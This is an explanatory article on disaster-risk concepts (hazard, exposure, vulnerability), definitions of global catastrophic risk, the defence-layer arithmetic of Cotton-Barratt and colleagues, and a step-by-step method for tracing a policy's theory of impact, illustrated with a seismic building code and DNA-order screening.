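# How a policy lowers catastrophic risk: tracing its effect on hazard, exposure and vulnerability

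## What are hazard, exposure, vulnerability and a theory of impact?

Disaster risk reduction is the field of research and policy that tries to reduce losses from earthquakes, floods, epidemics and industrial accidents by acting before they happen. People in the field divide risk into the dangerous event, the people and things in its way, and the weaknesses that let the event harm them. Climate scientists use much the same division, and researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole have more recently begun to borrow it. The division is useful for policy because it makes people specify which of these parts a measure changes, and how.

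Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to risk scholarship edited by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, illustrates these terms with an imagined earthquake that strikes a village in a seismic zone. The earthquake is the *hazard*, meaning the event, process or agent that can do the harm. The villagers, their houses and their grain are the *exposure*, which is whatever the hazard can reach. The village's *vulnerability* lies in its weak walls and lack of a warning system. The villagers have lived through disasters before, and they own useful tools and know how to use them. Such skills, resources and institutions make up their *capacity*. The relief they organise after the earthquake is the *response*, which is what people do just before, during or straight after the event. A response can also do damage, as when rescuers move rubble in the wrong order and bring down a standing wall.

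The same earthquake kills nobody under an empty valley and few people under a town of well-braced houses. Cooke adds that it might also set off a second hazard, such as a landslide above the village, or flatten the only granary, leading to famine and social strife.

Cooke treats risk as a function of all five parts but warns against using this as an equation to calculate risk. Some UN pages do print a formula that multiplies hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The parts overlap too much to be counted separately. In the village, the lack of a warning system counts as a vulnerability, but if the villagers installed one, most people would list it under capacity.

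### The UN and IPCC definitions

The two official sets of definitions that matter most here come from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments.

UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017) defines disaster risk as the loss of life, injury or damage to assets that could occur in a society or community in a stated period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". The definition is part of a terminology prepared by a United Nations working group and adopted by the General Assembly in February 2017, which also defines these four terms. A hazard is "a process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. Exposure is the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets in places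 prone to hazards. Vulnerability is the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm. Capacity is the strengths and resources that a community or organisation can use to manage the risk.

The IPCC defines risk more broadly, as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems". *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020) explained this definition to those writing the panel's latest full assessment. Under this definition, the risk from climate impacts results from hazards interacting with the exposure and vulnerability of whatever the hazards affect.

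That second list does not include capacity as a separate item. The IPCC also counts harm to ecosystems and species, including ecosystems with no explicit value to people, whereas UNDRR's definition centres on lives, injuries and assets. The IPCC does not require a numerical likelihood, which makes its definition easier to apply to catastrophes that have never happened. Reisinger and colleagues still ask authors to convey the nature and degree of the uncertainty.

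UN publications differ on whether armed conflict counts as a hazard, which matters for anyone concerned about nuclear war. The UN's 2017 definition excludes it on the grounds that humanitarian law and national legislation deal with it. But *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing published by UNDRR, reviewed a list of 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe, including international armed conflict.

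The IPCC also counts risks that come from *responses* to climate change. A policy may fail to achieve its aims or cause harm somewhere else. Reisinger and colleagues note that the scheme of hazard, exposure and vulnerability does not generally fit such cases, because the climate may play no direct part in them. The scheme describes how a hazard does harm, so an analyst who uses nothing else can miss the harm that a policy does.

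The word "mitigation" can also confuse people who read across the two fields. Disaster planners use it to mean reducing the damage from a hazardous event, while in climate policy it means cutting the greenhouse gas emissions that drive the hazard.

### Why a natural event alone does not make a disaster

Disaster researchers often say that "there is no such thing as a natural disaster", and PreventionWeb's *Disaster Risk*, a page on UNDRR's information site, repeats the saying. The UN's definition of a disaster reflects this idea, describing a serious disruption that arises when hazardous events interact with exposure, vulnerability and capacity. The argument for the idea came from dissatisfaction with older models of risk.

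According to Cooke, those models focused on the physical side of hazards and neglected how failed or mismanaged development contributes to disasters, so they could not explain why marginalised people suffer most. Researchers introduced the pressure-and-release model to fill this gap. It traces vulnerability through three stages. *Root causes* are large structures, such as economic systems and political processes, that determine who gets resources. *Dynamic pressures* are the more local and recent conditions that grow out of them. *Unsafe conditions* are the form vulnerability takes when the disaster happens. In the village, a few families might own all the level ground. A run of bad harvests might then bring in newcomers who need cheap houses quickly, and they might end up living behind unbraced walls on a steep slope before the earthquake strikes. PreventionWeb describes a similar mechanism,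 in which economic pressure forces people to live in unsafe places and disasters in turn make people poorer.

This view has changed official language. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from the UN disaster office (then abbreviated UNISDR), calls floods, storms, droughts and earthquakes "physical" rather than "natural" hazards. The glossary of the IPCC's latest assessment, *Annex I*, ties cascading impacts, where one disruption sets off a larger one, more to the size of the vulnerability than to the size of the hazard. Reisinger and colleagues add that social and economic change can even determine whether a risk rises or falls. Flood risk may fall although a river floods more often, if people have moved away from its banks or built better houses.

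It is less clear how widely the saying applies. Cooke applies it to asteroids, arguing that an impact can threaten humanity only because societies rely on systems it could disrupt. That is persuasive for an impact whose dust dims the sun and ruins harvests, but much less so for an object large enough to sterilise the Earth's surface, since no way of organising society would then help. Cooke concedes that disaster researchers developed the five-part model for their own field and that it may not translate perfectly to global catastrophes.

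### Global catastrophic and existential risk

The village earthquake is a local disaster. For the largest disasters, researchers also use the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk". In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for UNDRR and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) examined the competing definitions and found none that is settled or universally used.

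The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk", defined it in 2002 to cover outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, another philosopher, defined it in 2020 as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Sundaram and Mani's review uses a more concrete definition, a hazard's potential to cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide. The choice of definition matters in borderline cases. A permanent global tyranny in which billions of people go on living would arguably count under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, but it is hard to call that a collapse.

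"Global catastrophic risk" is the wider category, and most writers treat existential risks as its extreme end. Here the dispute is about numbers:

- Bostrom and Milan Ćirković drew the line at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss.
- A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation by Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put it at 10% of the world's population, which today would be roughly 800 million people.
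- Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25% in 2022, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They wanted a threshold that would set unprecedented catastrophes apart from those that people have already lived through.

Whether COVID-19 counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold chosen. Stauffer and colleagues estimate that it killed 6 to 20 million people, or around 0.1% of humanity. The upper part of that range exceeds the first threshold, but the toll was only about a hundredth of the second. The 1918 influenza also fell short of the second threshold, killing 5.4% of the people then alive by the highest estimate that Sundaram and Mani cite. A plan that would prevent another COVID-19 therefore lowers global catastrophic risk under the first definition but may not lower it under the second.

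Both reviews call the 10% figure arbitrary. Stauffer and colleagues still use it in their definition, but they report criticisms that it has no time window and overlooks the wider social and ecological damage that may make a later catastrophe more likely. In 2014, Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh proposed a definition that doesn't depend on the number of deaths. They define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. Sundaram and Mani find this more meaningful, but it is harder to apply in advance because nobody knows the limit of that resilience. For judging a policy, it probably matters more that an advocate states a threshold than which one they choose.

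Nearly all of these definitions describe an end state that has to become less likely, but not how to make it less likely.

### What a theory of impact is

A *theory of impact* is the stated chain of causes through which a policy's advocates expect it to lower a named risk. It depends on a *risk model*, which is an explicit account of how a hazard leads to a specified harm, given in words, a diagram or numbers. A *pathway* is one chain of steps in that model, from first cause to catastrophe. The policy has to change a step on some pathway, and that change is always relative to the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the policy.

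A theory of impact is different from the policy's aim and its outputs. People with incompatible plans can share an aim such as "fewer deaths in earthquakes". Outputs are the things that officials produce and can count, such as a printed building code, forty trained inspectors or a thousand permits. A government can deliver all of these and roofs may still collapse in an earthquake.

A theory of impact is closest to the "theory of change" that people use to plan and evaluate social programmes. Both are accounts of how and why activities should lead to results, with the assumptions written out. A theory of change can cover any result a programme aims for, such as literacy, income or trust in the police. A theory of impact, as used here, has to trace the effect on a specific risk through a change in the hazard, the exposure, the vulnerability, or people's capacity and response. This distinction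 is a convention, and many writers use the two phrases interchangeably.

In AI governance, the study of how people and institutions make decisions about AI, the phrase "theory of impact" goes back at least to September 2020, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe used it in the subtitle of his essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. Dafoe (2020) does not define the phrase, but sets out a two-stage model of how research has an impact. Research first produces assets, such as technical solutions, strategic insights, competent advisers and credibility. Those assets then help people who face important decisions, from AI researchers to generals and heads of state, to decide well. Dafoe argues that most of the value of research lies in building up the field rather than in written answers. His model ends at the decision. A policy's theory of impact starts roughly there and describes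 how the decision affects the risk.

Dafoe also adopted Ord's term *risk factor* for a condition that raises existential risk indirectly. A breakdown of trust between states would be an example, because it would weaken their ability to act together against several dangers at once. A theory of impact may include a risk factor, but this makes the causal chain longer.

### One building code, written twice

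Suppose that the government of the province around the village wants to act. A bare proposal might read:

> The province will adopt a modern seismic building code to protect its people from earthquakes.

With a theory of impact, the same policy might read:

> Strong earthquakes hit this valley about twice a century, and most of the deaths occur when unbraced walls give way and heavy roofs fall. The code will require every new house to have braced walls and steel ties between the walls and the roof. Inspectors will visit each site before the roof goes on and will have the power to stop the work. Builders will therefore fit the bracing and the ties, so fewer new houses will collapse and fewer people will die in the next strong earthquake than would have without the code.

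The second version may be wrong, but a critic can now see where. If most deaths in the valley come from landslides, the first sentence is wrong and the rest hardly matters. The inspectors matter too. The UN working group called systematic enforcement "a critical supporting requirement" for building codes. The second version also makes clear that the code doesn't change the hazard or the exposure. It affects only vulnerability, and only in houses that haven't been built yet.

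Some made-up figures show how much that last limit could matter. Suppose the village has 500 houses and its people replace ten a year. After a decade there are 100 new houses, and if half the builders comply, 50 of them meet the code. Even if those 50 could never collapse, nine households in ten would be about as vulnerable as before. The bare proposal gives nobody a reason to find the real figures. Someone who did find them might conclude that the province should spend part of the money on *retrofitting*, which means reinforcing existing buildings with standard measures such as braces and roof ties.

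The longer version also has a gap. Steel and inspections cost money, and the poorest families may respond by building without a permit, perhaps on steep ground where no inspector goes. Some of the danger would then move from falling roofs to landslides. *Substitution* is when a danger, or the people who cause it, moves from a blocked pathway to an open one. It is an example of what the IPCC means by a response that creates harm elsewhere. To close the gap, the province would have to decide who pays for the steel.

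## Should a policy aim at the hazard, the exposure or the vulnerability?

The province that wrote the building code could not prevent earthquakes, so it could only move people off dangerous ground or strengthen their houses. Governments often have more options against larger threats. To reduce the risk from a pandemic, for example, a government can restrict the laboratory work that might start one, prepare to isolate the first cases, or store food and medicine so that more people survive. No budget fully covers all three, and researchers disagree about whether the hazard, the exposure or the vulnerability most deserves the money.

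### The argument against a focus on hazards

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, first published in 2018, that researchers who study existential risk focus too much on hazards. The researchers they criticise pick an event that could kill everyone, such as a nuclear war, and trace a fairly short causal path from it to extinction. Liu and colleagues accept that such an event would be sufficient to end humanity, but deny that it is necessary. Societies might also decline slowly, in the "boring apocalypses" of the title, as several ordinary troubles make one another worse.

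Suppose, for illustration, that humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction this century from engineered pandemics and a 4% chance from everything else. A policy that removed the pandemic risk would leave the 4% unchanged. Liu and colleagues worry that politicians would seize on a simple technical fix of this kind, assume that the danger had passed and neglect slower, more expensive reforms.

A policy aimed at one hazard does leave other routes to catastrophe open, but so does a policy that repairs one weakness. Evidence that the same weakness lies on many routes would favour work on vulnerability, because one repair would then make catastrophe less likely by all of them.

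Liu and colleagues cite histories of collapsed civilisations as evidence, in which small shocks brought down societies already under strain. Those collapses were regional, and people elsewhere carried on. Liu and colleagues answer that once-separate civilisations have since merged, so the same causes might now do damage everywhere. That is possible, but they don't estimate how likely it is. They make a good case that a list of hazards misses some routes to catastrophe, but it remains unclear whether those routes contribute more risk than the listed ones.

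Liu and colleagues' longest example is artificial intelligence. When they wrote, most of the debate about its existential risk concerned whether a future machine far more capable than people would share human goals. They point out that much weaker systems could also raise the risk. Better surveillance might let one state locate another's hidden nuclear forces, which would upset deterrence. Unemployment and propaganda caused by AI might leave governments less able to cooperate on any danger, including those unrelated to AI.

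They sum up their view of risk in a formula common in disaster studies:

> Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

They use the three terms much as disaster researchers do, but they apply the word "existential" to different factors. An existential hazard is an event large enough to overwhelm any society. When the vulnerability or exposure is existential, the world is so fragile that a minor event could set off its collapse, though some trigger is still necessary.

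### Four kinds of vulnerability

Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them, borrowing three of their four categories from law:

- **By existence.** Human beings need food, water and air almost without interruption, so a long winter after a volcanic eruption could starve them.
- **By omission.** Nobody has put a useful defence in place. When the paper appeared, the technology for defending the Earth against asteroids existed, but no one had deployed it.
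- **By negligence.** People have built something that does its job but breaks too easily. Engineers have made national power grids so centralised and uniform that a solar storm could disable them.
- **By intention.** Somebody keeps the weakness because it is useful. A nuclear power that stands ready to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack accepts some chance of a war by false alarm, because readiness deters its enemies.

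They further divide omission and negligence into three forms: built, such as a flaw in a widely used computer chip; institutional, such as a bureaucracy with bad incentives; and cultural, such as a habit of distrusting the authorities during disasters.

According to Liu and colleagues, law and policy can do more about a vulnerability the further down this list it comes. A government can certainly change its launch orders more easily than human metabolism. But people will defend a weakness they want to keep. To deal with an omission, a government has to find the money for whatever is missing. To deal with negligence, it usually has to persuade or force an owner to replace equipment that works well enough on most days. An intended vulnerability is probably the hardest of the three politically, since the state that relies on it will want another way to deter its enemies before it gives anything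 up.

A policy that aims at exposure often depends on people giving up a place they value, and many will refuse. New Orleans, for example, lies on the banks of the Mississippi, between a lake and the Gulf of Mexico. After Hurricane Katrina, some people argued for abandoning the city. The US government instead spent billions on rebuilding it and gave residents incentives to return, knowing that it would remain unsafe even behind better defences. People stay in New Orleans because of their culture, history and livelihoods, and they stay in Tehran, Kathmandu and San Francisco for similar reasons.

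Liu and colleagues concede that adaptation cannot protect against some hazards. Stronger institutions and larger food stores would not help if a physics experiment altered the surrounding region of space so that life could not continue, or if the universe were a computer simulation and someone switched it off. In such cases, a policy can only aim at the hazard.

Their categories are less distinct than the list suggests. They call the physics experiment an extreme hazard in one place and, because people decide to run it, a case of exposure in another. Their table also lists misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) among the intended vulnerabilities, although most readers would call it a hazard. A danger's label is therefore a poor guide to where a policy should act.

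### Tracing vulnerability to its causes

The pressure-and-release model, used earlier to explain why the poor suffer most in disasters, extends the choice of target to the causes of vulnerability. It comes from *At Risk*, a book by Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon, Ian Davis and Ben Wisner whose second edition appeared in 2004. In the model, the hazard presses on people from one side and a "progression of vulnerability" presses from the other. This progression runs from root causes through dynamic pressures to unsafe conditions. People can do little to hold back most natural hazards, so they release the pressure mainly by reducing vulnerability.

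*At Risk* opens by connecting disaster risk with the vulnerability that many people acquire "through their normal existence", and a second model in the book describes how people get access to resources and make a living.

In the village on the fault line, a different policy could address each stage of the progression. The building code deals with an unsafe condition, the unbraced walls. Cheap housing on firm ground would deal with the pressure that drives newcomers onto the steep slope. Land reform would deal with a root cause, a few families' ownership of all the level ground. Land reform would also protect people from floods and landslides, which braced walls might not. But it might take decades, the families would resist it, and many things could keep a new land law from making houses safer.

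In a chapter on anthropologists' views of vulnerability, Faas (2016) reports complaints that vulnerability frameworks are hard to measure, treat people as if they had no agency, and reinforce stereotypes of the Global South. Measurement matters most here. Planners can count asteroids or nuclear warheads, but if they can't measure vulnerability, they will struggle to tell whether a policy has reduced it.

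Root causes also exist on a global scale. A firm that keeps no spare stock and buys only from the cheapest supplier saves money every year, while a worldwide shortage mostly hurts other people. The same is true of a country that stops growing several crops to specialise in one. Nobody intends the resulting fragility, and no firm or country can remove it alone. A policy aimed at the root cause would have to change what firms and countries gain from cutting their reserves.

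### What a survey of 302 hazards found

The UN briefing by Stauffer and colleagues, written with the International Science Council, is one of the larger attempts to identify which hazards could cause a global catastrophe. They started with hazards because most research on global catastrophes is about them, and because they wanted to work out the matching exposures and vulnerabilities afterwards. They surveyed experts on eight types of hazard, from floods to cyberattacks, about which of 302 listed hazards could escalate to a global or existential catastrophe, and by what mechanism. The briefing draws on 254 responses.

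They ranked the hazards by agreement among those who answered. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought that it could escalate, so it scored 100%. Flash floods divided the respondents almost evenly, with 38 saying yes and 39 saying no, for a score of 49%. Stauffer and colleagues left out any hazard with fewer than five responses. The ten with the highest agreement were:

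- *geological:* volcanic gases and aerosols
- *biological:* deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- *technological:* nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and failures or attacks involving internet-connected devices
- *social:* international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes

This ranking is a limited guide to policy. It orders hazards by the share of respondents who agreed that each could escalate, which is weak evidence of how probable or severe the result would be. If all five people asked about one hazard said yes, it would rank above another for which 90 of 100 did. None of the nine extraterrestrial hazards on the list, which include near-Earth objects, reached the top ten, although asteroids are a common example in writing on extinction. Respondents also pointed out that the list omitted climate change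 and artificial intelligence, which Stauffer and colleagues treat as processes that create or amplify other hazards.

Several of the ten are also arguably vulnerabilities rather than hazards, even though the survey asked about hazards. Antimicrobial resistance makes infections difficult to treat, and infrastructure disruption cuts people off from power and communications they can't do without. Stauffer and colleagues read the results as support for the idea that combinations of hazards and vulnerabilities, more than single hazards, would lead to a global catastrophe. That fits the argument of Liu and colleagues, but the survey collected expert opinions and can't show how much a given policy would achieve.

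### The arithmetic of three defence layers

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) offer a numerical way to compare policy targets. They describe three *defence layers*, or stages at which people can stop a danger from causing extinction. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making long-term recovery impossible.

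For a given danger and a given period, such as the years up to 2100, they define three probabilities:

- *c* is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe.
- *g* is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has started.
- *e* is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction, given that it has become global.

The probability of extinction is then

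> p = c × g × e

A policy that halves *c* changes the probability to (c/2) × g × e, which is half of *p*. Halving *g* or *e* has the same effect, because *p* is the product of all three. Subtracting a fixed amount *d* from *c* lowers *p* by d × g × e, which is a share d/c of the original risk. The same subtraction therefore removes a larger share of the risk when the factor is smaller to begin with. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should compare relative cuts and ask which factor they can halve the most times.

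The table compares three policies for a danger with c = 0.1, g = 0.5 and e = 0.02, which give p = 0.001.

| Policy | c | g | e | Chance of a global catastrophe (c × g) | Chance of extinction (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Cut g by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| Halve e | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Halve c | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.0005 |

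Cutting *e* from 2% to 1% prevents two and a half times as much extinction risk as cutting *g* from 50% to 40%, even though it is a smaller cut in percentage points.

The halving rule treats the layers as equal only if extinction is the only outcome that counts. In the table, halving *c* and halving *e* are equally good at preventing extinction, but halving *e* leaves the chance of a global catastrophe at 5%, while halving *c* lowers it to 2.5%. Someone who also cares about the billions of people who might die in a catastrophe that humanity survives should prefer to halve *c* if the two cost the same. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call avoiding catastrophe altogether the most desirable outcome.

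In practice, the choice between layers usually depends on cost, and a large asteroid is the clearest example. The damage would be worldwide almost from the moment of impact, with no smaller disaster to contain first, so *g* is close to 1. Halving *g* would be as valuable as halving any other factor, but it would require keeping half of all such impacts from becoming global disasters after they had happened. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues doubt that much can be done at that stage. They would put the money into finding and deflecting asteroids, which lowers *c*, and into securing the food supply, which lowers *e*.

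Where all three layers have a fair chance of working, they recommend spending on each, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. Suppose the first halving of *e* costs $10 million, the first halving of *c* costs $20 million and the first halving of *g* costs $30 million, and each further halving of a factor costs four times as much as the last. A planner with $10 million should halve *e*. A planner with $60 million can halve each factor once, which cuts *p* to an eighth. Spending only on *e* would pay for two halvings, with $10 million left over, and would cut *p* to a quarter. The advice to spread money across the layers therefore suits large budgets, and a small charity may do better to pick one.

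### How the layers fit hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Roughly, prevention works on the hazard, response on exposure and resilience on vulnerability. Deflecting an asteroid removes the hazard. Isolating the first people infected with a disease limits other people's exposure to it. Food stores that last through years of failed harvests make survivors less vulnerable to starvation.

Hazard, exposure and vulnerability correspond only loosely to the layers of prevention, response and resilience, because they are parts of a situation, while the layers are stages in a process that gets steadily worse. Any of the parts can matter at any stage. Braced walls reduce vulnerability, but they also count as prevention if they hold and keep a strong earthquake from causing a catastrophe. A drug that doctors give during an epidemic is part of the response, but it may weaken the hazard itself. An underground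 refuge adds to resilience by reducing exposure, since it keeps a few people out of the hazard's reach. Capacity, the fourth item in the UN's definition of disaster risk, contributes to all three layers.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also use some words differently from the UN. In the UN's terminology, "response" means emergency services and public assistance during and immediately after a disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the word for anything that stops a catastrophe from becoming global, even work done years in advance. The UN uses "resilience" for any community's ability to resist a hazard and recover from it, whereas Cotton-Barratt and colleagues usually mean the ability of humanity as a whole to recover from a global catastrophe. A town that rebuilds within a month of a flood is resilient in the UN's sense, but its recovery may have no effect on *e*.

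### When multiplication misleads

The two products in this section look alike but are quite different. Liu and colleagues say in a note that theirs expresses a relationship between variables and is "not a mathematically valid equation". Nobody has defined a unit of vulnerability, so nobody can say what it would mean to halve it. Cooke similarly objected to treating the parts of risk as terms in an equation. Liu and colleagues' formula is best read as a list of things to check, and as a reminder that there would be no risk if any one of them were entirely absent.

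By contrast, p = c × g × e is a valid equation. Extinction by this route requires a global catastrophe, and a global catastrophe requires a catastrophe, so the three probabilities multiply exactly. The layers don't have to be independent, but *g* must be the chance that the response fails *in cases where prevention has already failed*. An analyst who uses the response's failure rate in drills or ordinary emergencies may get a result that is far too low.

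Two defences can fail together because something defeats both. Suppose each fails in 10% of cases. If the failures are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. But suppose that in 5% of cases a long power cut disables both. If each still fails 10% of the time overall, then in the remaining 95% of cases each fails for its own reasons about 5.3% of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.95). The chance that both fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053, or about 5.3%, which is more than five times the 1% for independent failures. Once the first defence has failed, the second fails about 53% of the time.

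Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it changes which improvements are worth making. If the owners of both defences halved the failures specific to each one, the joint failure rate would fall only from 5.3% to 5.1%. Halving the frequency of the power cut would lower it to 2.8%. A policy that strengthens one defence after another can therefore achieve little while the shared weakness remains. Sometimes the remedy is simple, as when Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

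They also acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions between layers and between risks. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic are part of the response, but they might slow research on a treatment that would have made the disease survivable. The restrictions would then lower *g* but raise *e*, and their benefit would be smaller than the halving rule predicts.

Separate events can also combine. In 1977, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted traffic there, and the crowding prevented the usual safety measure of using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues fear that one global catastrophe could similarly leave humanity so weak that a second one causes extinction, although people would have survived either of them alone. Calculating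 *p* for each danger separately and adding up the results would miss this risk.

### Cascades between systems

Some global catastrophic risk is systemic, meaning that it comes from how the world's economies, technologies and governments depend on one another. Damage in one system can become the hazard for the next. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal, which cost billions of dollars in lost trade. This small hazard caused a large loss because so much trade passes through the canal. Human reactions can also make the damage worse. When food prices jump, some governments restrict exports to protect their own people, which usually pushes prices up further.

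Researchers call this process *amplification*. They distinguish it from vulnerability, which a system has before anything happens to it. But the two are closely related, and three trends probably increase both. Trade, travel and communication connect more of the world. Farmers rely on fewer crops, and manufacturers on fewer suppliers. And most people now depend for survival on technology they could not replace if it failed, such as the industrial production of fertiliser.

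Connections also protect people, but they can make a large disaster possible even as they make small ones rarer. If ten villages put all their grain into one shared store, a bad harvest in one village no longer causes hunger there, because the other nine make up the difference. But a fire in the store now threatens all ten. The villagers might not notice this risk for years, because the disasters they used to see were the small ones. Keeping two stores in different places would retain most of the benefit without exposing all the grain to a single fire.

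Some dangers also stay dormant until conditions change. Governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or an economic collapse then stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly, just when people were least able to cope. An estimate of climate risk that assumes the spraying continues would leave out this danger.

Such chains are easy to draw, and they deserve the same scrutiny as claims about any single hazard. Some writers fear that climate change could cause the world's food supply to collapse. Sceptics reply that crop yields have risen greatly since 1980 despite warming, and they expect further gains to outpace the losses. They still expect famines in poor regions and worry about the conflicts that might follow. The two sides disagree about how far the damage would spread. A formula that multiplies fixed factors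 cannot settle this, because the factors change as the damage spreads.

### Conditions that favour each target

Reducing the hazard makes most sense when the danger comes from a few identifiable sources and little could limit the harm once it started. Examples are a physics experiment that might destroy the planet and a laboratory working on an exceptionally deadly virus. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that the people who create a risk often have the most power to prevent it, which is a reason to start with them. Prevention is harder when the hazard comes from the behaviour of hundreds of millions of people, as with greenhouse gas emissions, because everyone has to cooperate. It can also fail against people who mean harm, if they switch to another method.

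Reducing exposure works best against hazards with a limited reach, such as floods and landslides, or those that spread through contacts people can interrupt, such as epidemics. If cases in an epidemic double every three days, a government that acts nine days sooner does so when there are an eighth as many cases. Only small groups can escape a hazard that covers the whole planet. Refuges might allow humanity to survive such a catastrophe, but they would prevent almost none of the deaths. Their value against extinction is also disputed, since the researcher Nick Beckstead has argued that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide much of the same protection.

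Vulnerability is the better target when nobody can stop the hazard or knows what it will be, or when several hazards would strike at the same weak point. Large volcanic eruptions are one example. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or greater at one in six per century, and they cite estimates that the loss of food afterwards could affect between 1 billion and 2.9 billion people. They report that no global fund exists specifically to prepare for such eruptions. Food that people can produce with little sunlight would help after an eruption of this size, and equally after an asteroid impact or a nuclear war that filled the sky with soot. But such preparation tends to be slow, its effect is hard to measure, and many of the weaknesses exist because they save somebody money.

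The right target for a policy can also depend on how a given hazard unfolds. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare two nuclear wars. In one, a faulty warning system sets off a launch, and a nuclear winter then destroys the harvests. In the other, a conventional war escalates, and some people survive the bombs and the cold, but their descendants never regain the technology they would need to survive a later disaster. More reliable sensors and emergency food would help in the first case, while the second requires diplomacy before the war and a way to preserve technical knowledge after it. All four policies could be described as reducing the risk of nuclear war, so a planner has to know the pathway before choosing among them.

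## How is a policy traced to the step it changes?

To know the pathway, somebody has to write it out and then check, link by link, whether the policy reaches it. No official standard says how to do this, but several fields offer parts of a method. Disaster studies and existential-risk research contribute the practice of naming a harm and dividing the risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Safety engineers write accidents out as chains of steps. People who evaluate social programmes list the assumptions behind a plan and ask what would have happened without it. Combined, these practices give a procedure of eight steps:

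1. Name the harm and its threshold.
2. Write one pathway to that harm as a chain of steps.
3. Mark each step as hazard, exposure or vulnerability.
4. Say whom the policy binds and what they will do differently.
5. Join that behaviour to a step on the pathway, and state the direction and rough size of the change.
6. List the assumption behind each link, and the counterfactual.
7. Look for substitution and check the timing.
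8. Say what observation would show that a link has failed.

The result is two chains, one from the policy to behaviour and one from behaviour to risk. In the first, a government writes a rule, officials enforce it, and people act differently. In the second, that change in behaviour makes a step towards the catastrophe less likely or less harmful. Either chain can fail even if the other works. In the village on the fault line, builders might ignore a code that would have saved lives, or they might all obey it and most of the deaths might still come from landslides.

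Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, a defence against deliberately caused pandemics, can illustrate all eight steps. Biologists routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Screening requires the supplier to check the requested DNA and the customer's identity before filling the order.

### Steps 1 to 3: the harm and the pathway

Suppose the harm is a deliberately caused pandemic that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Both the intent and the death toll in this definition affect how effective a policy of screening DNA orders appears. If the harm were any pandemic of that size, screening would seem less effective, because it can't prevent natural outbreaks. If the threshold were a thousand deaths, the analyst would have to count many small attacks that could never grow into a catastrophe.

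Cooke recommends being just as specific about the pathway. He asks what particular things would have to happen between an asteroid hitting the Earth and the last human dying. For the deliberate pandemic, a rough chain might be:

- A person or group decides to cause a pandemic *(hazard)*.
- They obtain what they need, including synthetic DNA *(hazard)*.
- They produce a dangerous pathogen and release it *(hazard)*.
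- Infected people pass it to others who share their air *(exposure)*.
- The outbreak outruns attempts to contain it and spreads worldwide *(exposure)*.
- People have no immunity or treatment, and essential services fail, so deaths pass the threshold *(vulnerability)*.

Engineers would draw this as an event tree or a bow-tie diagram, but a list is enough to start with. The labels are approximate. For instance, a lack of immunity also speeds up the spread.

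A chain like this can leave out the conditions that make each step more likely. Cooke imagines eco-terrorists driven by climate change, inequality and AI-powered misinformation to release several pathogens. The pathogens then wipe out humanity, largely because governments respond badly. He asks whether that would count as "extinction from synthetic biology". An analyst who listed only the laboratory work would miss most of the points where someone could have intervened.

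Screening acts on the second link, where the attackers obtain DNA, so it works on the hazard and belongs to the prevention layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would class this pandemic as a "malicious" risk, because a small group intends the harm. A natural pandemic has no such group, so the first three links don't apply to it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that natural and engineered pandemics might call for different policies even if they spread in the same way and damaged the same systems.

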